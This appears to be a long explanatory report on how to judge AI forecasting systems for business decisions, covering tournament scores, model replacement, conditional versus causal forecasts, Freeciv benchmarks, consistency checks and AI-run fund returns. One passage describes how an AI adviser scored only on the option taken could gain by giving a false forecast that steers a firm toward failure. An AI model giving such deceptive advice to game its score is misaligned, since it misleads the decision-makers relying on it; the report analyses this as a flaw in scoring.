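The mix of subjects in a test often reflects what is easy to collect. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,353 of 6,402 questions were about security and defense, and nearly all of those came from one database of armed conflicts. Questions from the betting site Polymarket leaned toward sports and cryptocurrency prices. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that AI systems may have an advantage on dataset questions, which reward looking up lots of data, and regards market questions as closer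 to human judgment. Good Judgment replies that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are effectively dataset questions. It says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks with little data.

Forecasting habits that usually help can also hurt when a question is unusual. Metaculus instructs its own bots, in their standard prompt, to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for a tournament in which 67% of the yes/no questions ended in "no". But firms often need strategic advice because their market may be about to change.

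Such habits can fail in forecasts about AI itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. Alexander counts the forecast as a miss. A 5% forecast of something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible.

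One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Alexander's stronger evidence is that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though he says some experts don't think AI is a special case. The misses are also related, because one unexpectedly fast year can make many forecasts wrong at once. Still, repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters' general skill did not fully carry over to AI.

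People who specialize in forecasting AI have had the opposite problem, predicting the technology better than politics and culture. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected that language models would become chatbots and then agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological versions. *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others, has also been roughly on track about technology, but it expected China to centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and those laboratories still compete independently.

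Nardo attributes these forecasters' success to extending steady trends in computing and AI capabilities, a method that can't predict how voters will react to job losses or whether the United States and China will negotiate. The evidence is limited to two scenarios, neither of which can be scored like a tournament forecast, and Nardo relies partly on Kokotajlo's own assessment of the first. But the directors can use the explanation to check how an AI system earned its record. If it did so by extending trends in steel prices, they have little reason to trust its forecast of how a foreign government will treat their takeover.

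They can look for this by splitting the record by subject and time frame, although each part will contain fewer questions. In the spring FutureEval season, the bot team scored −2.51 on yes/no questions and 3.47 on numerical ones, but Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples. A record with only five questions about government decisions is nearly worthless for judging the takeover, even if it has hundreds about prices.

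De Neufville points out that a single probability is of little use to people making a decision, who also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change that. Tournaments score the probability but not the explanation. A system that is accurate on ordinary questions may also not be accurate on conditional questions about what would follow from each option.

### When the model changes

A human forecaster will be much the same next year, but an AI system's record belongs to a particular model with particular instructions, search tools and settings. Bot makers in FutureEval may change any of these during the season, so even a single season's score can combine the results of different systems.

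Small changes to an AI system can affect its forecasting score. Metaculus also runs its own bots, which keep the same setup all season and differ mainly in their language model. In spring 2026, the bot using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 relative to the others with high reasoning but only 4.6 with standard reasoning. More reasoning helped in all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared. Changing the search provider usually made no clear difference, so some parts of a system may be safer to replace than others.

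If the pump firm discarded its records each time its provider replaced the model, it would never have enough results to trust any system. It could reasonably count some of the old results toward the new model, because a successor often comes from the same developer and uses similar training methods and the same tools. The bot team's improvement from −20 to about −1 within a year also suggests that newer systems tend to forecast better. Among the top ten bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey, all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model, and nine used GPT-5.4.

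But a newer model isn't always a better forecaster. With the same instructions and a high level of reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, below GPT-5.1's 11.3 and about the same as the older o3's 8.5. The differences are small enough to be luck, so these results can't establish that GPT-5.2 was worse, but the firm shouldn't assume that a newer version forecasts better.

A statistical rule of thumb shows how much an old record is worth. If successors are as likely to be better as worse, the old record counts for as much as this number of questions answered by the new model:

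σ² / (s² + τ²)

σ is how much the scores vary from question to question, s is the uncertainty in the old model's average, and τ is the typical difference in skill between a model and its successor. GPT-5.1 at high reasoning answered 295 questions, with σ of about 36 and s of about 2.1. If successors typically differ by 3 points, its record is about as informative about its successor as 100 questions answered by the successor itself. If they differ by 7 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5.1's two reasoning levels, that number falls to about 25. Nobody yet knows the typical difference, and it may be larger for strategic questions than for tournament ones.

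The directors can reduce this uncertainty by running the old and new versions on the same open questions before they switch. Because both versions forecast the same events, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and the comparison needs fewer questions than comparing two separate records would. The directors should also look at individual disagreements. If the old version gave a supplier's bankruptcy a 30% chance and the new one gives it 2%, they need to find out why, even if the two versions have similar average scores.

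The old version's record can justify asking the new version for advice while the new one builds its own record. It is a weaker reason to let the new version make decisions, because even with the same average score, the new version may make kinds of mistakes that the old one never made. The firm could therefore require its provider to announce replacements in advance and keep the old version available for several months. Until the new version had answered enough questions, a person would again make the decisions that the firm had delegated to the old one.

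## Forecasts of what a decision would cause

Before voting on the takeover, the pump firm's directors want to know how much buying the rival would change their firm's prospects. Forecasting tournaments barely test this, because most of their questions are about whether something will happen. A conditional forecast, such as a 40% chance that the firm meets its profit target if it buys the rival, comes closer to what the directors want to know. A causal forecast estimates how much the decision itself would change the chance of meeting the target.

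The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, when superforecasters still led on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, who spoke to people at the institute, the systems did significantly worse on the conditional questions and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. He gives no scores and doesn't describe the questions, so readers can't tell how large the gap was. The experts he interviewed in November 2026 thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions and expected it to improve gradually rather than suddenly. They were working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

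The Forecasting Research Institute relies on conditional forecasts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build networks of linked questions about AI risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities in biology. The institute now also uses AI models to produce similar forecasts automatically. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47% probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030. Forecasts that assumed faster AI progress than the model had predicted were typically 1.42 times as high.

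The project's web page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), describes conditional forecasts as a way to study how AI capabilities and policy interventions affect the risk. How they affect it is a causal question, and even a correct conditional forecast can give the wrong answer to it.

### How a correct forecast misleads

Suppose market conditions for pump makers are equally likely to be bad or good. In bad conditions, 80% of firms buy a rival to make up for lost orders, compared with 20% in good conditions. The table shows how often firms meet their profit targets.

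| | Bad conditions | Good conditions | All firms that made this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm buys a rival | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Firm doesn't buy | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Difference | +10 points | +10 points | −20 points |

A purchase raises the chance of success by 10 points, from 20% to 30% in bad conditions and from 70% to 80% in good ones. Yet buyers succeed less often than other firms, because four out of five buyers are in bad conditions and four out of five other firms are in good conditions. The success rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40% for buyers and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60% for other firms.

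In a hypothetical case, a perfectly calibrated adviser forecasts a 40% chance of success if a firm makes a purchase and 60% if it doesn't. Directors who read the difference as the effect of buying would turn down a purchase that would have helped them. To judge that effect, they need to know that 55% of firms would succeed if all of them bought and 45% would if none did.

Ordinary scoring doesn't catch the mistake. If a tester scores both kinds of forecast on what happens to these firms, the adviser who says 40% and 60% gets an average Brier score of 0.24, while one who gives the causal answers of 55% and 45% gets a worse score of 0.26. The tester would therefore keep the adviser whose forecasts mislead the board. The two kinds of forecast would agree if firms decided at random whether to buy a rival, but they don't.

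In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the forecasting company FutureSearch reports asking Claude Opus 5 about a US law to pause the training of the most advanced AI models. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion if the law passed by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law itself a 1.5% chance of passing by then, and explained that Congress would act so quickly only after some great shock, which would also cause the damage. A policymaker who saw only the two disaster forecasts might wrongly conclude that the pause would make a disaster about eight times as likely. The author considers the model's answer a well-reasoned conditional forecast and blames the question.

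The same forecast would be useful to an insurer, who cannot influence the law and wants to know what kind of world to expect if it passes. Conditional forecasts suit events the user does not control, such as a recession or a foreign election. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for its conditional tool, directs users to a separate tool when they control the condition.

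### Splitting the forecast by background conditions

Alexander describes a possible repair that he discussed with the institute's experts. Instead of asking one question about buyers and one about other firms, the directors would ask for a forecast under every combination of relevant background facts, then compare forecasts in which only the purchase differs. To get a single number, they would average over the conditions:

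P(success if the firm is made to buy) = Σ P(condition) × P(success given purchase and condition)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. The calculation weights each condition by its share among all firms rather than among buyers, which removes the distortion.

Ten yes/no facts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so forecasting each one with and without the purchase takes 2,048 forecasts. No human panel would answer that many questions, but an AI system can for a modest fee. Alexander says at least one company already tries something like this, though he knows of no studies of how well it works.

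The method assumes that the list contains the right facts. If the directors include steel prices, exchange rates and eight other things but leave out market conditions, the 2,048 forecasts may reproduce the wrong answer in more detail. Including something close to the right fact isn't enough either. If the directors don't know the true conditions and instead split the forecasts by an industry survey that identifies them correctly 80% of the time, the purchase still appears to reduce the chance of success, by 12 points instead of 20, when it actually increases it.

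Adding facts to the list can also make the forecast worse. If the list includes whether the rival's engineers stay, and the purchase drives them away, comparing only cases in which they stay leaves out part of the damage. The facts therefore have to date from before the decision, and someone has to judge which of them influence both the decision and the outcome. That judgment can't be checked from the scores, because an adviser with the wrong list can be perfectly calibrated, as the one who said 40% and 60% was.

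Many of the 2,048 forecasts will also concern combinations that almost never occur. A firm with an archive of 40 old proposals can use it to test at most 40 of the forecasts.

FutureSearch takes a simpler approach, telling its forecasting system to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, to treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and to let other people react realistically. The company says this works when someone specific is deciding and supplies the context, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse. The idea is sensible because whatever led a board to consider a purchase, for example, is already true when the directors vote, so it should affect the forecasts for both options equally.

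A board may have only a week before it votes on a takeover that would be hard to reverse. FutureSearch warns that when a committee makes a decision, a forecaster starts to reason about how the members came to agree. That warning applies to boards, since they are committees. FutureSearch's evidence that its method works is its own reading of the system's explanations. The track record it advertises is that of the underlying forecaster, so it doesn't show that the estimated effects are right. Directors can at least ask for the forecast twice, saying once that the board chose the purchase and once that a coin toss decided it. If they supply otherwise identical facts, a large change in the forecast suggests that the system is still drawing conclusions from the choice itself.

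### What anyone can score in 100,000 forecasts

AI systems can now produce conditional forecasts in large numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) presents 100,000 of them by Mantic, a forecasting company. Mantic's system forecast the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500, a list of about 500 large US companies, under 50 geopolitical and economic scenarios. It forecast each figure twice per scenario, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it doesn't.

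Each scenario either happens or doesn't, so at most half of these 100,000 forecasts can ever be scored. The rest describe a 2027 that nobody will observe. A scenario's estimated effect on a company is the difference between a forecast that assumes the scenario happens and one that assumes it doesn't. Only one of the two can be scored, so none of the 50,000 estimated effects can be checked directly.

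The scorable half contains less information than its size suggests. There will be only about 1,000 actual results, one revenue figure and one earnings figure per company, and each will be used to score 50 forecasts. If each scenario has a 10% chance, about five will happen. Roughly 45,000 of the scored forecasts would then be ones that assume a scenario doesn't happen, which should differ little from ordinary forecasts for 2027. Only about 5,000 would be the interesting ones, about what a war or a debt crisis does to each company, and they would come from just five events, all in the same year.

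An overconfident forecast can win in a single year, as it can in a single tournament. In Mantic's simulation of 250 worlds, an overconfident forecast beat a calibrated one 60% of the time, although it was much worse on average. The published accuracy figures come from a different kind of test, 200 numerical questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, where the system did about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at a fifteenth of the cost. This is a good reason to use the system for ordinary forecasts of company results, but it is little evidence of how accurate the system is on the scenarios.

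Scoring forecasts about a firm's own options only for the option it takes can reward bad advice. Suppose an adviser believes the pump firm has a 60% chance of meeting its target if it buys the rival and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If the adviser says so, the directors buy, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. If the adviser instead claims that the purchase has a 1% chance of success, the directors don't buy. The adviser is then scored only on the honest 5% forecast for not buying, with an expected score of about 0.05, and nobody scores the false 1%. An AI system trained on such scores could learn to steer firms toward predictable failure. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies problems in which a forecast influences the outcome it describes.

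### Replaying a saved game

A tester has to see the outcome both with and without the decision to fully score a causal forecast. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) points out that real data seldom include outcomes under settings the tester chose, so causality researchers have long used simulations in which they can compute every effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute chose Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on the Civilization series. Over hundreds of turns, several civilizations build cities, trade, develop technology and fight. A tester can save a game, change one thing, and let the computer players continue from both versions.

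*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes how the institute turns this into a test. The testers stop each game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report of about 300 lines, with tables of each civilization's cities, treasury, technologies and wars, and maps of its territory. The forecaster then answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether the Komi civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The outcomes can't be in any model's training data, and the testers can produce them immediately. The main set has 4,655 yes/no questions and 2,310 numerical ones from 11 games.

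Two small experiments tested causal forecasts. In one, the researchers switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in the other, they added 500 gold to its treasury. They asked each model for forecasts with and without the change mentioned in the prompt, and compared both with what happened in the changed game. In both experiments, all nine models in the comparison gave forecasts that were closer to the outcome on average when the prompt mentioned the change.

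To check whether the models were reacting to the word "if" rather than to the change itself, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score stayed almost the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. With the real change of government, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues infer that the model was responding to the content of the condition, but they call these experiments demonstrations, not a full test of causal forecasting.

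### The right direction and the wrong size

A larger test, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), came four months later. It used 475 Freeciv games and eleven kinds of change, from extra gold to a more hostile attitude between two civilizations. Each saved game was continued in four versions: two without a change, one with the real change, and one with a placebo, a change too small or irrelevant to matter. Eleven language models forecast quantities such as military strength with and without each change. The difference between a model's two forecasts was the effect it predicted for the change.

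The main score for the size of the effects is

1 − (sum of errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the actual effects)

where both sums ignore plus and minus signs. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If extra gold actually wins a civilization two cities and a model predicts five, the score is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5.

All eleven models scored below zero on the main set of games, so they would have done better to predict that nothing would change. Claude Opus 5 came closest with −0.08, while nine of the others were below −0.3 or close to it. Because chance events make the two versions of a game diverge, the researchers estimate that even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the saved game could reach only about 0.39, but randomness can't explain a negative score. The models changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes, and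 between 17% and 35% of the predictions that got the direction right were more than twice as large as the actual change.

The models were better at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall, and ten of the eleven did so correctly more often than chance. They also improved with help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and 0.13 when it had tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. So part of the problem was missing knowledge, some of which a firm can supply for its own business.

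Models that were good at ordinary forecasts weren't reliably good at predicting the effects of a decision. GLM-5.3 was the best model at forecasting quantities in unchanged games, but Opus 5 scored about twice as high as GLM-5.3 at predicting the direction of effects, on a scale where chance is zero. The researchers also had four models advise another model that was playing the game. In 36 games, plans that used advice from Opus 5 or Sol scored about 1.3 points higher in the game than plans the player had reviewed itself. Plans that used advice from Kimi K3 scored 0.7 points lower, although Kimi was the best of the four at ordinary forecasts. This is weak evidence because there were only four advisers, but it concerns the step that tournament scores leave out.

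In one game, the player took a warning that it might lose a city under certain conditions to mean that it certainly would. Opus corrected this and advised spending the remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another game, Sol recommended raising taxes at the expense of research to pay for defenses against an attack that never came. A board that receives a memo recommending a "prudent" takeover faces the same question of what it would give up if the threat isn't real.

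When the pump firm asks the system about the takeover, it can add a placebo question: how would the profit forecast change if the board met on Thursday instead of Tuesday? If the forecast changes noticeably, a similar change for the takeover would be weak evidence that the takeover affects profit.

### More capable models with worse forecasts

The Freeciv games also exposed a failure that yes/no questions conceal. For *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), the institute's researchers asked models for distributional forecasts, which describe the whole range of possible values. For example, a model had to estimate the treasury levels that a civilization had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of staying below. The scoring rule, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so it penalizes a forecast more the further its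 range lies from the actual value.

Among 28 models, the more capable ones tended to make better forecasts at 30 turns ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between forecast score and general capability (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). At 210 turns ahead, the correlation was −0.42, so more capable models tended to do worse. More capable models still did better on yes/no questions about the same games.

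More capable models did worse when growth accelerated and then ended abruptly. They recognized the growth more accurately and raised the top of their forecast range accordingly, but hardly changed the bottom. When a war or collapse ended the growth, the upper figures were far too high. To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until public health measures reduced them, and more capable models again did worse (−0.62). When the growth was steady before a similar drop, more capable models did better (0.61).

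The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, US house prices before the 2008 crisis, and hyperinflation. The researchers chose those cases because the trend was known to have broken, which makes the failure look more common than it is. US measles data from 1928 to 1962 provide a fairer test because the researchers used every season with adequate data, and the correlation was still −0.42 at 16 weeks ahead. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such reversal.

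Telling the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases in a particular country restored the advantage of the more capable ones, but naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation. In one response about Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stop the inflation but still extrapolated the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

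Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in the study, so the results don't show whether the newest systems still do this. They are still a reason for the pump firm to ask for ranges. Suppose orders for a new hydrogen pump double every year and have reached 1,000. Two advisers both give an 80% chance that orders in five years will be above today's level, so they get the same Brier score whatever happens. But one gives a 10% chance of more than 8,000 orders and the other a 10% chance of more than 30,000. If the board sizes its new factory by the second adviser's upper figure and the market collapses, the firm could be ruined, and the board couldn't have told the two advisers apart by their scores on the yes/no question.

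### From Freeciv to a takeover

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that skill measured in Freeciv may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries. The game has written rules, and its computer players follow fixed programs. A business competitor who hears of the takeover may cut prices, make a counteroffer or lobby the regulator, and may change its response next time based on what happened.

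Alexander makes a narrower defense of the game. He argues that the real world is harder to forecast, but that the loss of accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions may be similar in both. Some evidence supports a link to real-world accuracy for ordinary forecasts. Across 30 models, yes/no scores in ForecastBench-Sim correlated moderately (0.43) with scores on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 between their overall score and three real forecasting leaderboards, though each comparison covers only four to six models. These results don't show that a system able to predict the effect of 500 gold in the game can also predict the effect of an acquisition.

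A poor result in the game isn't conclusive either, because a model may have read far more about mergers than about the inner workings of Freeciv. Sol's improvement with a manual suggests that such knowledge matters. The overreaction to placebos is more worrying, because recognizing an irrelevant change takes little special knowledge. Until someone tests a system on business questions, directors should put more trust in its claim that a purchase would help than in its claim that profits would rise by $40 million.

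These experiments also haven't tested whether a model confuses the 40% and the 55% in the earlier example. A tester would need to compare the model's forecasts for civilizations that became republics by their own choice with its forecasts for those the tester converted, and check whether the model tells the two apart. The institute has planned questions about the first group, but its release doesn't yet include them. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) describes such a test for models that forecast series of numbers. It generates data in which a hidden cause influences both a setting the user controls, such as a price, and the outcome, such as sales. The tester knows the true effect of the price and can compare it with the difference between the model's two forecasts. Removing the hidden cause's influence on the price then shows what an experiment would have found.

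Testing a forecast of how people will respond to a decision requires real people. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) sets three conditions for a direct test: the tester or the system selects the action, a person responds, and someone compares the response with a forecast made for that action. The pump firm could meet all three by offering some customers a new maintenance contract and scoring the system's forecast of how many accept. It could do this dozens of times a year to learn how well the system predicts its customers' responses, but it can't repeat an offer to buy its rival that often.

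### Checks that need no outcome

Directors can detect some errors in a set of forecasts before any of the outcomes are known. Suppose the system gives a 40% chance that the competition authority approves the takeover, and a 50% chance that the rival's largest customer stays if the takeover is approved. The probability that both happen must then be 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If the system gives 30% when asked for that probability directly, at least one of its three answers is wrong. Someone who could bet against the system at those odds could guarantee a profit of ten cents per dollar at stake.

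Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten checks of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, with 500 sets of related questions for each. Forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores, and for checks on conditional probabilities the correlation exceeded 0.9. That would make consistency an early, easily measured indicator of accuracy, including for questions about the distant future. But the researchers tested only a limited set of forecasters and caution that the pattern may not hold for later ones.

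It could also disappear once developers aim for consistency directly. A system that says 50% to every simple question and 25% to every pair of them passes the check above, even though its answers contain no information about the events. FutureSearch has its system forecast both branches of a condition together so that the forecasts stay coherent. This is good practice, but the coherence then comes partly from the procedure, so it is weaker evidence of the forecaster's skill.

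Coherent forecasts can be wrong, and they can also be accurate but answer the wrong question. The adviser who forecast a 40% success rate for buyers and 60% for other firms would pass if asked for the overall success rate. Half of all firms buy, so those forecasts imply an overall rate of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%, which is correct.

The directors can expose that adviser with a different check, by asking how much the purchase would change the firm's chances in bad conditions, in good conditions and overall. Buying a rival doesn't alter the state of the market, so the overall effect must lie between the other two. If the system answers +10, +10 and −20 points, it has given a conditional forecast instead of the causal one the directors asked for. The check works only if the directors think to ask about market conditions, and a system that answers −20 to all three questions will pass it.

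## Investment returns as evidence of AI judgment

Investors quickly get measurable results from their decisions. Markets price shares, bonds and currencies every working day, including the ones an investor decided against. A fund that buys German bonds instead of Japanese ones can look up what the Japanese bonds would have earned, so it comes close to observing the counterfactual outcome. Verifying an AI system's judgment should therefore take less time in investing than in advising on mergers, though still much longer than one might expect from daily prices.

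### Bridgewater's AI fund

Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund company that manages about $102 billion, has a fund called AIA Macro that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. A macro fund bets on how economies and government policies will move the prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. Making such bets is closer to strategic judgment than rapid share trading is. Basak (2024) reports in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* that the firm tested its system by asking how asset prices would react if Donald Trump won the 2024 election and raised tariffs on Chinese goods.

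Bridgewater also tested the system with real money before it offered the AIA Macro fund to clients. Starting in late 2023, it let the system invest about $100 million of its main fund, Pure Alpha. AIA Macro opened on July 1, 2024, with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients.

People still handle risk management, data acquisition and trade execution at the fund, according to Basak, and Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen*, a profile of the executive in charge, refers to "human-driven risk controls". Institutional Investor's *Behind Bridgewater's Surge* (2026) reports that people train the machine that determines the trading rules rather than writing the rules themselves. Bridgewater's *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools* warns that the system's outputs will inevitably contain errors, possibly material ones, and that some flaws may be discovered only after substantial use.

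Bridgewater has delegated much of the judgment to the system, within limits that people set. In its public descriptions, the firm doesn't say how often people overrule the system, so the returns show only how well the people and the system perform together. If a risk manager halves a position that later loses money, the fund's return overstates the quality of the system's judgment.

Journalists have published these results:

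| Period | AIA Macro | Pure Alpha | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% | 34% | just under 17% |
| First half of 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| 2026 to late September | 16.4% | 18.4% | – |

The 2026 figures come from Sen's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* (2026) and Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater's Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026). Hedgeweek adds that AIA Macro has earned 13.2% a year since late 2023, a period that apparently includes the in-house test. Those test months are weaker evidence than the months since July 2024, because if the test had gone badly, Bridgewater would probably not have opened the fund and nobody would be quoting its returns.

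Nearly all of this information comes from Bridgewater or from people who spoke anonymously, because the figures are not public, as Sen explained when reporting the 2025 results. Bridgewater posted a summary of the Institutional Investor article. The summary omits the return figures but notes that those in the article are net. Bridgewater says in *AIA Labs* that its AI systems manage billions of dollars and are "generating alpha", which means returns beyond what general market movements explain. Matt's newsletter item *Bridgewater CEO* quotes the chief executive as saying that this alpha is "uncorrelated to what our humans do". Outsiders would need the fund's monthly returns to check this claim, but if it is true, the fund could be valuable to clients even in years when it trails the stock market.

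Independent evidence is scarce. *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP*, a profile based on the firm's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists $3.3 billion in gross assets and an annual audit. Auditors check whether a fund's accounts are correct, but they don't assess whether its profits came from skill.

### Why a good record takes years

The Sharpe ratio, S, which finance researchers also used in the tests on company headlines, is a strategy's yearly excess return divided by its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly returns. A strategy that beats safe investments by 5 percentage points a year with a volatility of 10% has a ratio of 0.5. After T years, the measured ratio has a standard error of about 1/√T. To stand two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck, a strategy therefore needs about

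T = (2/S)² years

This comes to 16 years for a ratio of 0.5, four years for a ratio of 1 and one year for a ratio of 2. *Bridgewater Review* (2019) gives a target of about 0.85 for one of the firm's human-led funds, which would take five and a half years to confirm. A skilled investor tested for these lengths of time would have only an even chance of passing. Reaching the 80% statistical power that the pump firm's directors wanted would take about 31 years for a ratio of 0.5.

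Measuring returns daily hardly shortens the wait. Daily figures give a much better estimate of volatility, but the average yearly return depends almost entirely on the fund's starting and ending values.

AIA Macro's published returns are encouraging, but luck could explain them. The reports on the fund don't give its volatility. Institutional Investor calls the strategy "AIA Labs 15", and the 15 is probably a volatility target of 15%, since Bridgewater has labeled another fund by its 14% target. If safe investments paid about 4% a year, the fund's Sharpe ratio would be (13.2 − 4)/15, or about 0.6. After not quite three years, that is only one standard error above zero, and a fund with no skill would do at least as well about 15% of the time. If the true volatility was 10%, that chance falls to about 6%.

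A single good quarter can also noticeably raise a multi-year average. At the end of June 2026, Sen put the fund's average return since late 2023 at 11.3% a year. By late September it was 13.2%, because the fund had gained almost 8% in three months.

Comparison with other macro funds doesn't settle the matter either, because results vary so widely among experienced managers that one strong year is weak evidence of good judgment. Institutional Investor's *Macro's Old Guard Is Running in Place* reports returns for funds with human managers ranging from a gain of 16.7% to a loss of 13.9% over the first ten months of 2026. The top fund lost 6.4% in October alone, so it must have been up about 25% at the end of September, when AIA Macro was up 16.4%.

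### The best of 100 worthless strategies

The formula for T assumes that the developer chose one strategy before measuring it, but developers of trading systems usually try many versions and present the best. Suppose they test 100 strategies over five years, and none has any skill. The measured yearly ratios will vary around zero by luck, with a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The highest of 100 such ratios is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, or about 1.1, which would pass the test of two standard errors if presented alone.

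Backtests make this kind of selection easy, because a developer can try hundreds of trading rules on old prices in a day. The fund in *Bridgewater Review* started in November 2010, but its history goes back to June 1992, so more than 18 years of it are simulated. An investor can't treat those years like real ones, though they don't show that Bridgewater chose the version with the best simulated past. Language models add the problem of leakage, because their training text may cover the test period. In a small test in *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026), DeepSeek 3.2 beat a buy-and-hold portfolio by 20.7 percentage points in a period its training text covered, and trailed it by 1.0 in a later one.

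In 2014, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction called the deflated Sharpe ratio. It compares a strategy's measured ratio with the best ratio that luck would be expected to produce among all the strategies tried, which is

S₀ = s × [0.42 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.72 × N))]

N is the number of independent trials, and s is the standard deviation of their measured ratios. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and Φ converts it back. The deflated ratio is then approximately

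Φ[(S − S₀) × √T / k]

Despite its name, the result is a probability, and the usual standard for taking a strategy seriously is at least 95%. The factor k is close to 1 if daily returns follow a bell curve. It is larger for strategies that earn small, steady profits and occasionally lose a lot, because a few calm years make such strategies look safer than they are.

Suppose a seller presents a strategy with a ratio of 1.5 over five years, and the ratios of the other strategies varied only by luck:

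| Strategies tried | Best ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.96% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 96% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 54% |

The same five years of returns can be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless as evidence, depending on how many independent strategies the seller tried before choosing this one. Sellers rarely disclose that number and may not know it, because colleagues abandon ideas without recording them and 100 slight variations of one strategy count as far fewer than 100 independent trials.

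Other basic information is often missing. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in trading, recommends reporting a strategy's trading costs, largest fall in value and capacity (how much money it can handle), as well as its Sharpe ratio. It finds that researchers report costs and capacity inconsistently.

Live returns avoid part of the problem, since nobody can go back and replace a losing strategy with a better one. For this reason, AIA Macro's results since July 2024 are better evidence than a backtest. But investors still choose among many live funds, and they hear more about the ones that do well.

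### From $35 to $2 million

In mid-2026, Alexander reported much larger gains that founders of AI forecasting companies had described to him. One founder said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, meaning that it buys some shares and bets against others so that general market movements largely cancel out. Alexander believes both founders, though he says the second result could be luck.

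Luck is a poor explanation for the Kalshi result, if the founder's account is accurate and complete. Two million dollars is about 57,000 times $35. A bettor with no edge who pays fair prices has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money that much, whatever their strategy, because with a higher chance such bettors would profit on average. Trading fees lower the chance further. Picking out the best result from many attempts would make luck a plausible explanation only if the number of attempts was enormous. If 100 start-ups had each opened ten accounts with $35 in each, the chance that even one account reached $2 million by luck would be below 2%.

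The gain also doesn't require superhuman skill. Suppose a system wins 60% of its even-money bets and always stakes a fifth of its funds. It would typically need about 545 bets to turn $35 into $2 million, or two to three a day for seven months. By the end, though, each stake would be about $400,000, and in many markets a bet that large would change the price substantially.

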